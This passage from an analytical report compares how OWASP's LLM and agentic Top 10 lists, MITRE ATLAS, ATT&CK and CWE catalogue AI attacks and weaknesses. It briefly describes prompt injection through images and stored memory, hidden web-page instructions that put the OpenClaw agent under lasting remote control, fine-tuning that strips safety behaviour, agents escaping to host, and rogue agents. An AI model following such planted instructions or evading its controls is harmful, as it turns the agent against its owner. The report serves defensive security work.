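|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection |
| 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure |
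| 8. Excessive Agency | 6. Excessive Agency | 3. Excessive Agency |
| 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3. Supply Chain | 4. Supply Chain |
| 3. Training Data Poisoning | 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 5. Data and Model Poisoning |
| 4. Model Denial of Service | 10. Unbounded Consumption | 6. Unbounded Consumption |
| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | 7. Misinformation |
| None | 7. System Prompt Leakage | 8. Hidden Context Exposure |
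| None | 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| 2. Insecure Output Handling | 5. Improper Output Handling | 10. Improper Output Handling |
| 10. Model Theft | Part of Unbounded Consumption | Part of Unbounded Consumption |
| 7. Insecure Plugin Design | Split between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain | Split between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain |

In 2026, OWASP widened several existing categories and added none. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and instructions planted in an assistant's long-term memory, where they can affect every later conversation. Data and model poisoning now includes attacks that use fine-tuning, a further round of training, to remove a model's safety behaviour. Improper output handling now covers insecure code written by AI assistants. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories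 would have fragmented the list without improving it.

OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure and widened its scope. The category used to cover the developer's standing instructions to the model, and now covers everything the application gives the model without showing it to the user, including tool descriptions and internal policies retrieved from a database. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this, and so to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

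Before this change, a developer who protected only the standing instructions might have satisfied the entry while exposing a list of tools, which would help an attacker write a more precise prompt. The new entry covers both. Widening a category also avoids the wait for a new edition with a new heading. Once the text mentions images, for example, a team that tests for prompt injection has a reason to include images in its tests.

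But wider categories distinguish less well between attacks. Suppose a team types fifty hostile prompts into an assistant, sees it refuse them all, and reports that it has tested for prompt injection. The report would be accurate under that heading, but the team would not have tested whether the assistant follows instructions in the background of a photograph, or whether it stores a hostile instruction and follows it the next day. These attacks also need different defences. Filtering typed text doesn't stop instructions in a photograph, and after an attack on memory somebody has to find and delete the stored instruction.

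A single category can also cover flaws of very different severity. Invicti reports that OWASP's severity scale for hidden context exposure runs from "informational" to "critical", where "critical" means the exposed material lets an attacker run code or extract large amounts of data. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing about a flaw's severity when a supplier admits only that it falls in this category.

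Widening a category also makes trends harder to see. If attacks through images doubled next year while typed attacks fell by the same number, the total for prompt injection would stay the same. Widening can make a particular risk harder to find, too. Model theft had its own entry in 2023 but is now part of unbounded consumption, a category mostly about running up costs and slowing down a service. OWASP put it there because an attacker can copy a model by sending it a very large number of queries. Limiting queries helps against both problems, but a company worried about losing its model may not think to look under resource use.

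The detail is now in the text of the entries. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) describes one scenario from the entries, in which an outsider plants text in a support ticket and the user's assistant acts on it with the user's access rights. But questionnaires and test reports often give only the category and its number. The number can mislead, since LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition.

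### The separate list for AI agents

OWASP also limits the scope of the list by leaving some risks to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it published on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The list for language model applications covers a model that serves as one component of a program. Once the model becomes an actor that can call tools, carry memory from one session to the next and set off consequences elsewhere, the project leads say, the risk moves to the agentic list. That list has ten entries of its own:

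| Number | Entry | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes the goal that an agent works towards |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent acts with access rights that the task does not justify |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker tampers with a tool or component that an agent depends on |
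| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | An agent runs code that its owner did not intend |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false or hostile material in what an agent stores or retrieves |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
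| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and does harm |

The two lists overlap. Excessive agency ranks third on the list for components, although it mainly concerns models with tools and permissions, which the project leads would define as actors rather than components. The prompt injection entry now covers hostile instructions in persistent memory, and the agentic list has its own entry for poisoned memory. An email assistant that reads a hidden instruction and sends files to a stranger would fit at least two entries on each list. OWASP acknowledges the overlap by adding cross-references and advising readers to use both lists.

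Overlap between the lists is inconvenient, but it rarely leaves an attack out. The greater danger is that a product changes after its owner has chosen a list, so that a different list applies. Suppose a company releases a tool that only summarises email, and its security team tests it against the list for language model applications. Six months later, a developer lets the tool send replies. The tool is now an agent, but nobody repeats the assessment because the company still thinks of it as a summariser. The company's test plan would then omit attacks that depend on sending messages, even though OWASP's lists include them.

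The same division can distort incident counts. The purchasing agents in the earlier example belong under ASI07 because they accepted messages from an impostor. But classifiers that used only the categories on the other ballot would have no category for these incidents, even though OWASP had published a suitable entry eight months earlier. Whether this happened depends on which labels the classifiers had.

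Neither list is meant for AI systems that do not use language models. For example, stickers on a road sign can make a car's vision system misread the sign, and this attack involves neither a prompt nor an agent with tools. OWASP has a separate Machine Learning Security Top 10 for such systems, so a team that tests a vision system against only the other two lists could overlook the attack.

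## How MITRE ATLAS admits and grades attack techniques

OWASP's list is limited to ten risks, but ATLAS has no fixed length, so MITRE can add a new attack technique without removing or widening an old one. MITRE wants evidence that the technique works, and since September 2025 it has graded that evidence in each entry. The lowest grade requires only a research result, so an attack can enter ATLAS before any criminal has used it, as long as somebody tells MITRE about it.

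### What an entry contains

ATLAS is a matrix whose columns are tactics, the aims an adversary pursues during an attack. Under each tactic, MITRE lists techniques and more specific sub-techniques. It also links defences, called mitigations, to the techniques they should counter. Case studies break an incident or demonstration into steps and match the steps to techniques.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, defines sixteen tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, such as initial access (getting into a system) and exfiltration (taking data out). The two found only in ATLAS are AI model access, which covers everything from using a product that contains a model to knowing the model's internals, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on. Every definition begins with what "the adversary" is doing, so an agent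 that causes harm without an attacker does not fit naturally into the matrix.

AI Agent Context Poisoning is one of the techniques that MITRE has added for AI agents. The table combines the definition in MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* with details from PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0080 |
| Description | An adversary manipulates the context of an agent's language model to change the agent's behaviour persistently |
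| Tactic | Persistence (keeping a foothold in the system) |
| Sub-techniques | Memory; Thread |
| Maturity | Demonstrated |

ATLAS distinguishes two variants of attack on a model's context, which is the text the model reads before it responds. In the Memory variant, the attacker gets the model to save an instruction that it will read again in later conversations. In the Thread variant, the instruction stays in the history of one conversation, so the user can escape it by starting another. OWASP's 2026 list groups attacks on memory with typed prompt injections, so it does less than ATLAS to separate attacks that need different defences.

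HiddenLayer, an AI security company, has shown how context poisoning can work on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Its researchers hid instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page would run a script that planted lasting instructions in its future system prompts, and the attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server. MITRE (2026) describes this case in a report on OpenClaw and grades context poisoning as "demonstrated". The report lists six mitigations, including logging and separating the agent's components. PromptRiskDB lists only one, so a team that takes its defences from this copy of ATLAS may miss most of MITRE's advice.

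### From proposal to publication

Outsiders can send MITRE a new case study, suggest a technique or comment on an existing one. They can also report a current incident to a separate incident-sharing database. Companies can join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose members work on ATLAS with MITRE's researchers. The centre's Secure AI project, which began in 2024, built new submission forms and procedures for outside contributors, according to Cunningham and Dotter.

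MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the guide to the files behind the catalogue, explains that the website first checks an uploaded case study automatically against a schema, which specifies the format of a case study. This check can catch a missing field, but people have to judge whether the attack worked and whether ATLAS already has a technique for it. Once MITRE has accepted the material, its software tests the data and generates the files that the website and other tools use.

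The technique called AI Service API shows how a single case can lead to a general entry. SesameOp, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer), received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. A defender watching the network would see what looked like ordinary use of an AI product. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, contributed to the case study of SesameOp and says that the backdoor inspired the technique. The entry covers AI services in general, which is useful to defenders because they have little reason to think OpenAI's service is the only suitable one. However, only the case study shows that the original evidence was one backdoor on one company's service.

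### Three grades of evidence

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduces the maturity grades in the notes for version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data, which came out in September 2025:

| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | The technique has worked in a red team exercise, in which friendly experts play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system |
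| Realized | A threat actor has used the technique in a real incident |

The lowest grade admits more than the usual description of ATLAS suggests. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* reproduces that description, which mentions real attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups, but not academic experiments.

A grade doesn't measure how difficult, common or harmful a technique is. MITRE grades one sub-technique, reading a victim's research in journals and conference proceedings, as "feasible". Doing the same with preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, is "demonstrated". An attacker can do either, so the difference must lie in MITRE's evidence for each. A technique can also have a higher grade than one of its sub-techniques. Acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and software, is "realized", but the sub-technique for datasets is only "demonstrated".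 A team that reads the broad entry's grade could conclude that criminals are already collecting datasets for their attacks, when the evidence concerns something else.

MITRE's OpenClaw report uses a technique's maturity grade "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". This is reasonable for attacks that victims notice and talk about, but it works badly for attacks such as training data poisoning, because the victim may never find out why a model misbehaves. Such a technique could keep a low grade for years while attackers used it. OWASP's incident counts may understate prompt injection for a similar reason.

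MITRE has also added a filter to the matrix that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones by grade. A busy security team might reasonably set it to "realized". A technique from new research would still be in ATLAS, but that team would not see it until a criminal had used it and somebody had reported the incident.

### ATT&CK's stricter rule

MITRE applies that restriction to all contributors to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional networks. According to MITRE's *Contribute*, ATT&CK does not accept hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept" or behaviour known only from red team exercises. Contributors must supply references or other evidence that real adversaries have used a technique. They must also name the existing entries they checked and explain how the new behaviour differs. MITRE uses many contributions to improve existing entries rather than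 create new ones.

The rule can cause a long delay. Suppose researchers demonstrate an attack in January, criminals first use it in September, and a security company publishes an account of the crime in December. ATLAS could include the technique a month or two after the demonstration, while ATT&CK could include it the following April, fifteen months after the demonstration. MITRE's *Version History* shows that ATT&CK's main releases come every April and October, but the release schedule accounts for only four of the fifteen months. The other eleven come from waiting for a crime and then for a public account of it.

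In return, ATT&CK's users know that somebody has used every technique in it in a real attack. A hospital with two security engineers can't prepare for every attack that works in a laboratory, and if it uses ATLAS, it has to choose among techniques with very different evidence behind them. This uneven evidence is the main drawback of ATLAS's looser rule, rather than the number of techniques, since ATT&CK is long too. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks alone in version 20, which came out on 13 October 2026.

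AI has nevertheless begun to appear in ATT&CK. Version 19, from April 2026, included "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services". SCYTHE, which sells tools for imitating attackers, points out that under ATT&CK's rule these entries mean real adversaries already use the methods. Version 20 added techniques that MITRE calls "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled", and a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 222 enterprise techniques for April. The total rose by only five in version 20, and those five may not all concern AI.

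The two AI entries in ATT&CK version 19 cover attackers who use AI, whereas ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems. Security specialists disagree about how much using AI changes an attack. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) argues that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions the same, so a catalogue of behaviour needs few new entries.

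*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched a year of real attacks involving AI to ATT&CK's techniques. Anthropic says in its summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. Attackers can use AI to chain together many parts of an operation, which makes the older ways of telling high-risk from low-risk attackers less reliable. Suppose an expert and a novice with an AI agent both break into a company using the same twenty techniques. Their ATT&CK profiles would be identical, even though the novice could run the same attack on a hundred other companies overnight. Even when the individual actions are old, their speed and combination can be new. ATT&CK catalogs individual actions, so adding more of them would not capture the difference.

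### How fast ATLAS has grown

ATLAS was fairly small for its first few years. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), an early set of release notes, reports 30 techniques, several imported from ATT&CK, and the notes for version 5.0.0 report 66. Figures for later releases come from third parties. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* covers version 5.4.0, from February 2026, and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) is an archived summary of the May 2026 data.

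| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.0 (October 2021) | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.4.0 (February 2026) | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 101 | Not given | Not given |

The February figure of 84 techniques is doubtful, because Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the same figure for version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and Zenity describes five techniques that MITRE added in its first update of 2026. Unless MITRE also removed some entries, one of the counts is wrong. The May figure probably excludes sub-techniques, because AICSR's sample of the entries contains none. If so, MITRE added 35 techniques in the eight months after version 5.0.0, almost as many as the 36 it had added in the previous four years.

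Much of the growth concerns AI agents. Version 5.0.0 added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, which MITRE describes as the result of work with Zenity. They cover ways to discover how an agent works, change its settings, steal the credentials stored with it and send data out through its tools. Zenity counts fourteen additions rather than fifteen, and says the two organisations adapted them from its AI Agents Attack Matrix. Vectra AI dates the update to October 2025, a month later than MITRE's notes do. Version 5.0.0 also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation, so a search for "plugin" in a current test plan may no longer find the technique.

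The five additions in early 2026 continued in this direction. Besides AI Service API, they include AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an agent that controls a browser into clicking a button or copying code. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning covers hostile material that an attacker leaves where an agent's tools will retrieve it. ATLAS has another technique for tampering with the tool, which PromptRiskDB lists as "realized" but with no mitigations. An agent's owner has to treat retrieved text as untrusted to stop data poisoning, and check the tool for changes to stop tampering.

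Cunningham and Dotter credit the Secure AI project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over twenty case studies by April 2026. Forty-five is about two fifths of the 112 techniques and sub-techniques ATLAS had in September 2025. The project's entries may overlap with those Zenity claims, so adding the two totals could count some entries twice.

The project also helped MITRE move to monthly releases, which now use dates as version numbers. A monthly release may not add new attacks. Release 2026.07 says it was last modified on 27 May 2026, the same date as release 2026.05, so either MITRE forgot to update the field or ATLAS changed little between the two releases.

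### OpenClaw as a test of speed

MITRE had a chance to test a faster process in early 2026. OpenClaw, originally called ClawdBot, is an open-source assistant that answers its owner through existing messaging channels, according to PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*. It can carry out tasks on the owner's systems without continuous supervision. Security researchers soon found several ways to turn this freedom against the owner, and MITRE analysed four of them:

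| Date of case | Finding |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control panels were open to the internet, and a researcher could obtain credentials for connected services and take over the agent |
| 26 January | An add-on with hidden instructions could make the agent run an attacker's code |
| 1 February | A single click on a hostile link could give an attacker control of the user's computer |
| 3 February | Hidden instructions in a web page could put the agent under lasting remote control |

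MITRE published its report on 9 February, fifteen days after the first case and six days after the last. By then, all four cases had ATLAS numbers. For the first, PromptRiskDB lists ten steps, ten techniques and no linked CVE record, so someone who followed only CVE could easily have missed it, though the third case has a CVE number.

MITRE matched the researchers' actions in the four cases to ATLAS techniques and graphed the routes through them. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says this revealed "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". A chokepoint is a step that many routes share, so blocking it should stop several attacks at once. The most common techniques were prompt injection, calling the agent's tools and changing its settings. These are sensible places to start, but the cases came from security researchers, who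 look for new attacks that make a striking demonstration. Criminals may be content with simpler methods, such as using a stolen password.

MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but does not mark them in its table. The table covers fourteen techniques, counting sub-techniques of prompt injection and context poisoning with their parents. Eight of the fourteen had been in ATLAS since at least September 2025. Two more came with the first update of 2026, which Zenity describes without mentioning OpenClaw. If those two were also in ATLAS before the investigation, only four of the fourteen could be new, not seven. MITRE may have counted sub-techniques separately or included some that are not in the table.

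Three of the remaining four, Drive-by Compromise, Malicious Link and Escape to Host, have the same names as established ATT&CK techniques. Escape to Host, for example, means breaking out of the isolated environment in which a program runs and reaching the computer underneath, which attackers did long before AI agents existed. Adding it to ATLAS is worthwhile because a team that protects an agent may not consult ATT&CK. MITRE also added it quickly, since AI Era places it in version 5.4.0, released in the same month as the report. But because the technique was already known, that speed is little evidence of how quickly MITRE can recognise an unfamiliar attack.

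The speed caused some problems. MITRE describes prompt injection, Drive-by Compromise and Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application with the same sentence about instructions in search results, messages and add-ons, so readers can't learn from it how to tell the three apart. The mitigations were "still under investigation" for three other techniques, including Modify AI Agent Configuration, which was already five months old.

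OpenClaw was also a favourable case, because anyone could install it and look for flaws, and the researchers who found them wanted publicity. The fifteen days therefore show how quickly MITRE can process public findings about a popular product. They exclude the time before the researchers found the flaws, and a company could learn little from them about an attack on a private system whose owner did not disclose it. Under ATT&CK's rule, none of the four demonstrations would have been enough to add a new technique.

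### Whose attacks get in

Contributors to ATLAS can have commercial reasons for contributing. Zenity, which sells products that protect AI agents, observes that buyers increasingly ask whether a security product's alerts correspond to ATLAS techniques. A vendor that helps write those techniques can expect its product to match them well. Zenity's competitors then have to describe their own products in categories adapted from Zenity's matrix.

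Cunningham and Dotter name sixteen organisations that contributed to the Secure AI project, including Microsoft, five banks and several security companies, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. Banks mostly buy AI systems and connect them to their own data, so they are well placed to notice attacks on those connections. They have much less opportunity to see tampering with a large model's training, because training happens inside the company that builds the model.

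That company has little reason to tell ATLAS about such an attack, because its customers might leave and it might have to explain which data it had used. A business whose private agent leaks its files also has little reason to report the leak, unless a law or a contract forces it to. OpenClaw's flaws became public because outsiders could examine the product without anyone's permission, which they can't do with a bank's internal assistant.

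None of this proves that vendors have distorted ATLAS. Companies began giving agents access to email, files and payment systems during the same period, so attacks on agents would probably have multiplied in any honest catalogue. Zenity's entries also describe real mechanisms, and several were useful in MITRE's analysis of OpenClaw. MITRE could help settle the question by publishing the proposals it rejects, its reasons, and the type of organisation that submitted each one. If MITRE rejected university proposals about training more often than equally well-supported vendor proposals about agents, that would suggest biased selection. If universities rarely sent proposals, MITRE would need to look for their findings itself.

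ATLAS no longer has to wait for a victim to disclose an attack. A university laboratory can poison a model in an experiment, publish the result and propose the technique to MITRE, which could include it as "feasible" in the next monthly release. ATLAS already has entries for poisoning training data and for publishing poisoned datasets. Secrecy is therefore more likely to leave an attack on training with a low grade and few case studies than to keep it out of the catalogue. But a bank that filters for "realized" techniques will see the entry for tampering with an agent's tools and could miss a form of training attack that its own model supplier has suffered and never disclosed.

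## How a new weakness is added to CWE

A laboratory that poisons a model can get its attack into ATLAS by showing that the attack works. CWE lists mistakes rather than attacks, so a new entry also requires somebody to identify the mistake that let the attack succeed. This took a long time for prompt injection. MITRE received a proposal for an entry in March 2023 and published one about twenty months later.

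### Four levels of weakness

MITRE arranges weaknesses in a tree, with the most general mistakes at the top. It describes each mistake along up to five dimensions: the behaviour that goes wrong, the resource involved, a security-relevant property of either, the technology and the programming language. An entry that specifies more dimensions is usually lower in the tree. The table combines definitions from MITRE's *CWE Glossary* and *CWE Mapping Guidance*. All four examples concern neutralization, the step that makes untrusted input harmless.

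| Level | Typical number of dimensions | What the entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | One or two, in very abstract terms | A theme shared by all the weaknesses beneath it | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
| Class | One or two | A mistake that can occur in almost any language or technology | CWE-77, command injection |
| Base | Two or three | A mistake with enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent it | CWE-78, operating system command injection |
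| Variant | Three to five | A mistake in a certain type of product, usually one language or technology | CWE-95, "eval injection", in which a program runs an outsider's text as code |

MITRE uses the base weakness "Use of Externally-Controlled Format String" (CWE-134) as an example of how to count dimensions. A format string is a template for printing data. The entry specifies three dimensions: a behaviour (using the template), a resource (the template itself) and a property (an outsider controls it).

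Counting does not always settle the level, because the ranges overlap. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, combines a behaviour (neutralizing), a resource (input) and a technology (language models), so it could be a base or a variant. MITRE chose base, although it defines a base as "mostly independent of a resource or technology" and this weakness can occur only in a product that uses a language model. The advantage of this choice is that MITRE can later add variants beneath the entry, such as one for instructions hidden in images.

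CWE-1039 covers inputs altered to fool a system that recognises images or sounds, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. Its level is harder to explain, because MITRE made it a class, a level above CWE-1427, although it also applies to one kind of technology. MITRE's *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form* describes the guidelines on levels as "not well-defined as of this time", so the level of an AI entry depends partly on the reviewer's judgment.

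Weaknesses can also combine in a chain, where one leads to another. MITRE gives the example of a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model returned (CWE-1426), which allowed an attacker's script to run in a web page (CWE-79). An analyst who recorded only CWE-79 would describe an ordinary web flaw and leave out the model's part.

A CWE composite is a set of weaknesses that must all be present at once, and removing any of them eliminates or greatly reduces the risk. Willison similarly explains EchoLeak as a combination of three conditions, but these would not qualify as a composite because none of them is a weakness. An email assistant is supposed to read private mail, accept messages from strangers and send replies, so MITRE would have to define the mistake as the decision to combine these features.

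### Entries that only group weaknesses

Some numbered entries in CWE are categories or views rather than weaknesses. A category groups weaknesses that have something in common. A view selects entries for a particular use or audience and presents them as a flat list or a hierarchy. The tree from pillars to variants is a view called Research Concepts.

Another CWE view puts every weakness in exactly one category. MITRE concedes that weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic" but considers the "forced bucketing" useful for some kinds of analysis. It also warns that categories differ in size partly because some areas of CWE are less developed than others. A category may therefore contain few AI weaknesses because people have done little work on the subject, rather than because developers make few mistakes.

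Each entry also has a mapping note on whether to use the entry to label real vulnerabilities. People may use an "allowed" entry, should not use a "discouraged" one and must not use a "prohibited" one. Views and categories are prohibited because they do not describe a mistake.

MITRE expects people to be tempted to use the category of AI-specific weaknesses as a label, and advises them to consider whether the weakness is unique to AI, "in which case a high-level Pillar or class might still apply". Someone who finds a new kind of AI weakness would then have to use a very general entry, perhaps CWE-707. But the CWE team also complains that labellers choose entries that are too broad. Both points are reasonable, but together they leave the finder without a good label until MITRE publishes a new entry.

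### From proposal to published entry

Anyone can propose a weakness through CWE's website. MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* requires contact details, a description, related weaknesses and references. MITRE's *External Submissions Review Phases* lists eighteen phases from receipt to closure and gives no deadline for any of them.

The CWE team first checks that the proposal is fit for public release. It then opens a discussion page for the proposal in its Content Development Repository on GitHub. A team member checks the proposal against a list of scope exclusions and common problems, and the team works with the submitter to try to resolve any problems before accepting or rejecting the proposal.

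Submitters also have to check whether CWE already covers the weakness. MITRE asks them to send a name and short description first, so that they do not waste time on an entry that already exists or that somebody else is writing. The result may be a change to an existing entry. In July 2024, for instance, MITRE added an example of manipulated AI output to the command injection entry, as Cisco reports. It also added AI vulnerabilities to the examples for SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query), path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) and code injection. Changing an existing entry is the right solution when only the source of the hostile input is new, and it helps developers who already know the entry to recognise the mistake in an AI product.

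If the weakness needs its own entry, MITRE asks the submitter to consider whether it is at a suitable level, and generally prefers new entries at the base level. MITRE also recommends suggesting a parent, which must be another weakness, not a category. The CWE team does its own analysis of where the entry belongs.

The name of a new weakness has to describe the mistake. MITRE's form gives the example of replacing "SQL Injection" with "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". CWE-1427 follows the same pattern and lists "prompt injection" only as an alternative term. The rule produces clumsy names, but it forces the submitter to say what the developer should have done. Researchers who can show that an attack works, but not which safeguard was missing, will struggle to name the weakness.

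Once the team accepts the idea, it asks the submitter for more than ten further details, including how the mistake arises, what harm it can do, how to reduce the risk, and an example with a corrected version. Real vulnerabilities are recommended as examples but not required, so CWE can list a weakness before any criminal has exploited it, which ATT&CK's rule would not allow for a technique. The submitter must offer at least one mitigation, but it only has to make the weakness rarer or less harmful. A rule that required reliable prevention might have kept prompt injection out, since nobody has a reliable way to prevent it.

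MITRE did not design the form for AI. Its list of technologies includes sixteen kinds of hardware component but nothing for AI except "Other". Its list of development phases runs from policy to manufacturing and omits model training. In its entry on unchecked AI output, MITRE therefore had to put its advice to train a model on both good and bad examples under "Build and Compilation".

AI-related proposals also go to the CWE AI Working Group. Its members, who come from industry and government, discuss which parts of a proposal are in scope and help write the entry. Cisco says its subsidiary Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, belongs to the group's leadership committee. Vendors therefore have some influence over CWE as well as ATLAS, although MITRE staff make the final edits.

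Finally, the team assigns a number, converts the text to CWE's data format, checks the details with the submitter and publishes the entry in the next version. The main releases from April 2025 to October 2026 were three to six months apart, so a finished entry could wait months to be published.

MITRE can correct or add to a published CWE entry. But if a change would alter the entry's underlying meaning, then according to MITRE's form, the team will retire the entry and create a new one. OWASP could extend its prompt injection category to images and long-term memory by rewriting the text. MITRE has to be more careful because thousands of old vulnerability records refer to CWE entries by number, and changing an entry's meaning would also change the meaning of those records. This limits how far MITRE can stretch an existing entry to cover a new attack class.

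### How CWE-1427 came about

MITRE credits three submissions on prompt injection in the history of CWE-1427:

| Date | Event | Approximate time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2023 | A contributor called Manjesh24 submits material on prompt injection | 20 months |
| 22 August 2023 | A contributor called JosephTLucas submits more | 15 months |
| 21 June 2024 | Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian makes the submission credited as the origin of the entry | 5 months |
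| 13 September 2024 | MITRE credits the AI Working Group for feedback over several meetings | 2 months |
| November 2024 | MITRE publishes the entry in version 4.16 | |

About three quarters of the twenty-month delay came before Rattray's submission. The process then took five months, which is not very long for a catalogue with a few releases a year. The twenty-month figure also understates how late CWE was, because it counts from the first proposal rather than the first public demonstration of the attack.

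MITRE does not explain why the first two submissions waited. They may have been incomplete, since the form warns that MITRE may give low priority to proposals that don't follow the guidelines, but MITRE still used parts of both in the final entry. The team may also have been unable to agree on the underlying mistake. MITRE has said that early research on a new technology tends to focus on attacks, their effects and countermeasures, and seldom on root causes. The AI Working Group was also writing its entry on unchecked output in June and July 2024, which suggests that AI weaknesses received more attention around the time of Rattray's submission.

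Outsiders could do little to speed up the process. In March 2024, anyone who wanted to follow proposals in the repository still had to email MITRE for access. MITRE opened the repository to everyone in April 2025, five months after CWE-1427 was published. A researcher can now see whether a proposal has stalled and add the missing evidence.

MITRE also narrowed the idea of prompt injection before publishing the entry. People use the term for almost any prompt that makes a model misbehave, but CWE-1427 covers a particular mistake in building prompts. According to the mapping note, a different weakness may be the cause in cases involving jailbreaks, sensitive information accidentally included in a prompt, or untrusted text from third parties. The narrower definition makes the entry more precise, but labellers have to find another entry for those cases.

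MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16* shows the total number of weaknesses rising from 939 to 940, so the new entry, CWE-1427, was apparently the only one added in version 4.16. In version 4.17, released in April 2025, MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the entry on unchecked output, still recommended CWE-77, command injection, for "most cases of 'prompt injection' attacks" and did not suggest CWE-1427.

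This could explain Microsoft's original label for EchoLeak. CWE version 4.17 was current when Microsoft published the record in June 2025, and the record had the CWE-77 label that August. There is no evidence that Microsoft's staff consulted the advice, but anyone who followed it would have chosen the same label. When MITRE adds an entry, it therefore also has to correct the pages that direct people to other entries.

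### The four AI weaknesses

By version 4.20, in April 2026, CWE had four weaknesses that MITRE considered specific to AI:

| Entry | Mistake | Level | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Failing to detect or handle inputs that somebody has altered to fool a recognition system | Class | Before July 2024; revised in versions 4.15 (July 2024) and 4.17 (April 2025) |
| CWE-1426 | Failing to check the output of generative AI | Base | 16 July 2024, version 4.15 |
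| CWE-1427 | Building prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to separate user input from the developer's directives | Base | November 2024, version 4.16 |
| CWE-1434 | Running a generative model with settings that produce too many errors | Base | Probably 9 September 2025, version 4.18 |

The date for CWE-1434 comes from *CWE-1434*, a post on the developer site DEV, and matches the release date of version 4.18.

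Four is a small number, but CWE as a whole grows slowly. In the 21 months between versions 4.15 and 4.20, the total rose from 939 weaknesses to 944. CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 account for two of those five, so MITRE was not ignoring AI in favour of other subjects. Still, having only four leaves large gaps. For example, none of them describes the mistake of training a model on data that an attacker could have poisoned.

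MITRE can add a weakness quickly, as it did with CWE-1426. Members of the AI Working Group created the entry in June and July 2024 and submitted it on 2 July, and MITRE published it two weeks later. The CWE project's leaders and many members of the group had decided that publishing it quickly and adding to it later would help users more than a long wait.

But MITRE discouraged people from using the new entry as a label, partly because the entry might change substantially as research progressed. MITRE also feared that analysts would misread the entry, which covers only a failure to check a model's output, and use it for other problems with output or for prompt injection in general. MITRE describes prompt injection as an attack that "works against many different weaknesses", so knowing that somebody injected a prompt doesn't identify which weakness was exploited.

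MITRE suggested older entries instead. If a product runs the model's output as code, the analyst should consider code injection (CWE-94). If the product should have converted special characters in the output before passing it on, improper encoding or escaping (CWE-116) is the better choice. These entries point to a specific repair, whereas a developer who learns only that the output went unchecked still has to work out what to check it for.

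GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* still listed the entry as discouraged for mapping in 2026, before the release of CWE 5.0. Three CVE records used it anyway, including one for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. MITRE's mapping notes evidently don't stop a numbering authority from choosing a discouraged entry. CWE-1427, which took much longer to write, has not had this restriction. CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail* likewise lists CWE-1434 at a preferred level for mapping.

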